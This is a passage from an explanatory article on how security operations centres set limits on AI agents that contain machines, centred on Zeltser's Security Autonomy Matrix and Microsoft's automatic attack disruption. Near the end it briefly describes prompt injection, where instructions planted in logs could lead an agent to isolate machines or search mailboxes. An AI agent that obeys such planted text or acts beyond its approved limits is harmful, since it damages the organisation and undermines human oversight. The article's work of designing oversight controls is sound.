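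All of these documents are advisory. The agencies call their points "recommended best practices", and a SOC that lets an agent isolate laptops does not break any rule in them. Legal duties come from other sources, and organisations can also be penalised under them for responding too slowly, as Capita's fine shows.

### Where the advice conflicts with automatic containment

Taken literally, the advice to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks rules out most of what attack disruption does. Disabling accounts during an attack is sensitive, and the system needs authority over a large share of the company's machines and accounts to do it.

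Attack disruption needs limits, although Microsoft could argue that the joint guidance doesn't cover it. The guidance focuses on agents built on large language models, while attack disruption uses specialised models to apply built-in actions. Specialised models are less likely to follow instructions planted in a log, but a wrong isolation does the same harm whatever kind of software chose it.

A better argument for automatic containment is that an attack can spread while responders wait for approval. The agencies recommend classifying an agent's actions by their potential impact, likelihood and reversibility, but those criteria leave out the harm an action might prevent. Microsoft (2026) reports that a type of phishing campaign that took about 14 days a year earlier recently ran in 85 minutes and grew from 10 targeted users to 3,000. If it grew evenly, it reached about 35 more users every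 minute, so a ten-minute wait for approval would have exposed about 350 more people. Microsoft has a commercial interest in faster response, and being targeted isn't the same as being compromised, but the example shows that a rule based only on the risk of acting can lead to the wrong decision.

The Australian test of narrow, preapproved and reversible actions works well for the running example. Isolating one laptop for a limited time passes, but isolating a domain controller fails because it affects the whole company and costs 2,000 people a working day that they can't get back.

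The term "preapproved" fits attack disruption less well, because Defender can disable accounts at a company that never opened the settings and so has not approved anything. Microsoft introduces each new detector gradually across its customers, but a new customer gets automatic containment from the start, instead of increasing autonomy as confidence grows. A SOC can correct this without turning the system off by reviewing the list of actions, rehearsing how to reverse each one, and recording who accepted the default.

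### How many SOCs have made the decision

Surveys suggest that many SOCs started using AI before deciding how to control it. The SANS Institute, a security training organisation, surveys SOCs every year. Elastic's *2026 SANS SOC Survey* (2026) reports that 79% of SOCs use AI tools, but only 36% have built them into a defined workflow. If both figures are shares of all SOCs, 43% of SOCs use AI without such a workflow. If the 36% refers only to SOCs that use AI, about 51% of all SOCs do.

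*The Security Autonomy Matrix* (Zeltser, 2026) cites a separate SANS survey on AI, which found that 41% of organisations use generative AI for security tasks under a strict policy and 39% use it informally with no policy.

These percentages measure how organised the use of AI is, not how much authority AI has. An analyst who pastes an alert into a chatbot counts as using AI, and so does a SOC whose agent disables accounts. A defined workflow might also place no limits on what an agent can do. The surveys therefore support the view that governance lags behind adoption, but they don't measure how often AI contains machines without approval.

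### The Security Autonomy Matrix

Zeltser, a security specialist who also writes for SANS, designed the matrix so that a team can record these decisions in one place. Otherwise, people have to search tool settings and written procedures and ask colleagues to find out what an agent may do. Each row covers one workflow, such as isolating machines or removing phishing emails, and records how independently the AI may act, who is accountable, where a person can approve or reverse an action, what harm remains possible, and when the team must reconsider the arrangement.

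The matrix has five levels of autonomy, adapted from those for self-driving cars. Zeltser's summary for SANS defines them as follows:

| Level | Division of work |
|---|---|
| L0, Manual | A person does everything |
| L1, Advisory | The AI recommends, and a person acts |
| L2, Supervised | The AI acts after a person approves each action |
| L3, Conditional | The AI acts alone within set limits, and a person handles exceptions |
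| L4, Independent | The AI acts alone, and a person audits its actions afterwards |

The largest step is from L2 to L3, where the AI first acts without approval. Attack disruption with default settings is at L3 or L4, depending on how closely the SOC monitors its actions. A matrix would show that a device group set to "Semi" is at L2 for some file removal but not for containment.

A team sets the level separately for five classes of action: Read, Write, Send, Spend and Delete. Send means communicating with anyone outside the team, and Spend means committing money or credits. A Write is a change that the AI can undo itself in the same system. If the AI can't fully undo a change without a backup, the action is a Delete.

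Under this test, even killing a process is a Delete, because restarting the program doesn't restore the contents of its memory. Quarantining a file is also a Delete, because recovery depends on a stored copy that the security product eventually discards. Zeltser doesn't let safeguards change an action's class, since a misconfigured quarantine would make a supposedly reversible action permanent.

Isolating either the laptop or the domain controller counts as a Write because the AI can reconnect the machine, so the class alone would give both the same level. Zeltser separates such cases by "blast radius", the amount of damage a wrong action could do, and by whether someone can reverse the action faster than the damage spreads. The approval rule for each row has to reflect both factors.

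When one action falls into several classes, the lowest of their levels applies. If an agent may isolate machines at L3 but needs approval to contact outsiders, an action that isolates a supplier's machine and emails the supplier needs approval.

### A row for the laptop and the domain controller

Zeltser includes a sample row for isolation, with invented values. The agent starts at L2, where an analyst approves each isolation. After a quarter of accurate isolations, it could move to L3 for up to five workstations per incident, if the detection is high-confidence. Isolating any server or a sixth workstation would still need approval from the incident response lead.

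The row below adapts this to the imagined company after such a promotion. Its values are also invented.

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Workflow | Containing a machine after a SIEM alert |
| Autonomy | Read L4: searches logs and EDR records. Write L3: isolates up to five workstations per incident, or blocks one suspicious connection on a server. Delete L2: kills processes and quarantines files |
| Accountable person | SOC manager |
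| Gate | An analyst approves every Delete. The incident response lead approves isolating any server, after calling its owner. The on-call analyst can release a workstation at once |
| Residual risk and safeguard | Five people could lose working time, so every isolation pages the on-call analyst. An attacker could spread from the domain controller while the lead decides, so the software pages a second person after ten minutes |
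| Reconsider when | The agent's model changes, it isolates a server without approval, or more than one in five of at least 20 proposed workstation isolations are wrong. The row expires after six months |

Under this row, the agent would isolate the finance laptop immediately. On the domain controller, it would block only the suspicious connection and ask the incident response lead whether to isolate the machine fully. The policy verifier and the EDR software would have to enforce these limits, because the matrix only records them.

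Zeltser adds a rule for agents that read text from outsiders, as almost any agent that reads security logs does. Because of prompt injection, the team should either require approval for every action where a mistake would be seriously harmful or irreversible, or tighten the agent's limits. In the row, the laptop action has limits, since losing five laptops for a few hours is tolerable, while isolating the server needs approval. Read access also needs a limit, because planted instructions could make the agent search mailboxes it has no reason to open.

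### When an agent has earned more authority

The matrix grants an agent more autonomy based on its record. At L2, however, a record of completed isolations also reflects the approver's work. In the earlier example, 80 of an agent's 100 proposals were justified, and an approver with the error rates from Bono's trial accepted about 70 of those and 11 of the 20 unjustified ones. About 86% of the completed isolations (70 of 81) were therefore correct, compared with 80% of the proposals. The approver no longer filters proposals after a promotion, so the SOC should count every proposal in the agent's record, including those the approver refused.

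A quarter without errors may also include only a few cases. If an agent proposes 20 isolations and all are correct, its true error rate could still be as high as about 14%. That is good enough for laptops, because the earlier calculation showed that acting without approval was better once more than about 7% of proposals were justified. But 20 correct isolations would not support a claim of 99% precision, and results on laptops are little evidence of how the agent would perform on domain controllers.

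Zeltser's sample row suggests withdrawing or withholding autonomy after two false isolations in a quarter. A fixed number is easy to apply, but a busy SOC is more likely to reach it than a quiet one with the same error rate. If 1% of isolations are wrong, a SOC that makes 500 in a quarter has a 96% chance of at least two errors, while one that makes 20 has a 2% chance. An agent that is wrong half the time would have only a 25% chance of reaching the limit if it made two isolations. The row above therefore uses a share and a minimum number of cases. A busy SOC might add a fixed limit as well, to protect its help desk.

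An organization should reconsider an agent's authority when the underlying model changes, because it granted that authority based on how the agent performed with the old model. This is hard to do when a product changes continuously. Microsoft improves its detectors this way instead of in single releases, so customers may not know when the system has become different from the one they approved. Major announcements, such as the Defender changes in Microsoft's *Ignite 2026* (2026), at least give customers a date to check their settings and retest the system.

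Every row also expires, and if the accountable person doesn't renew it in time, everything above L2 drops to L2, including searches. Zeltser intends the inconvenience to prompt a quick renewal. But an agent that runs four searches on each of 10,000 alerts a day would need 40,000 approvals a day, and an infected laptop would stay connected until someone approved disconnecting it. For containment, the SOC should start the renewal weeks before the expiry date and name a deputy who can complete it. It could also let searches continue after the row expires if they stay within the data the agent needs.
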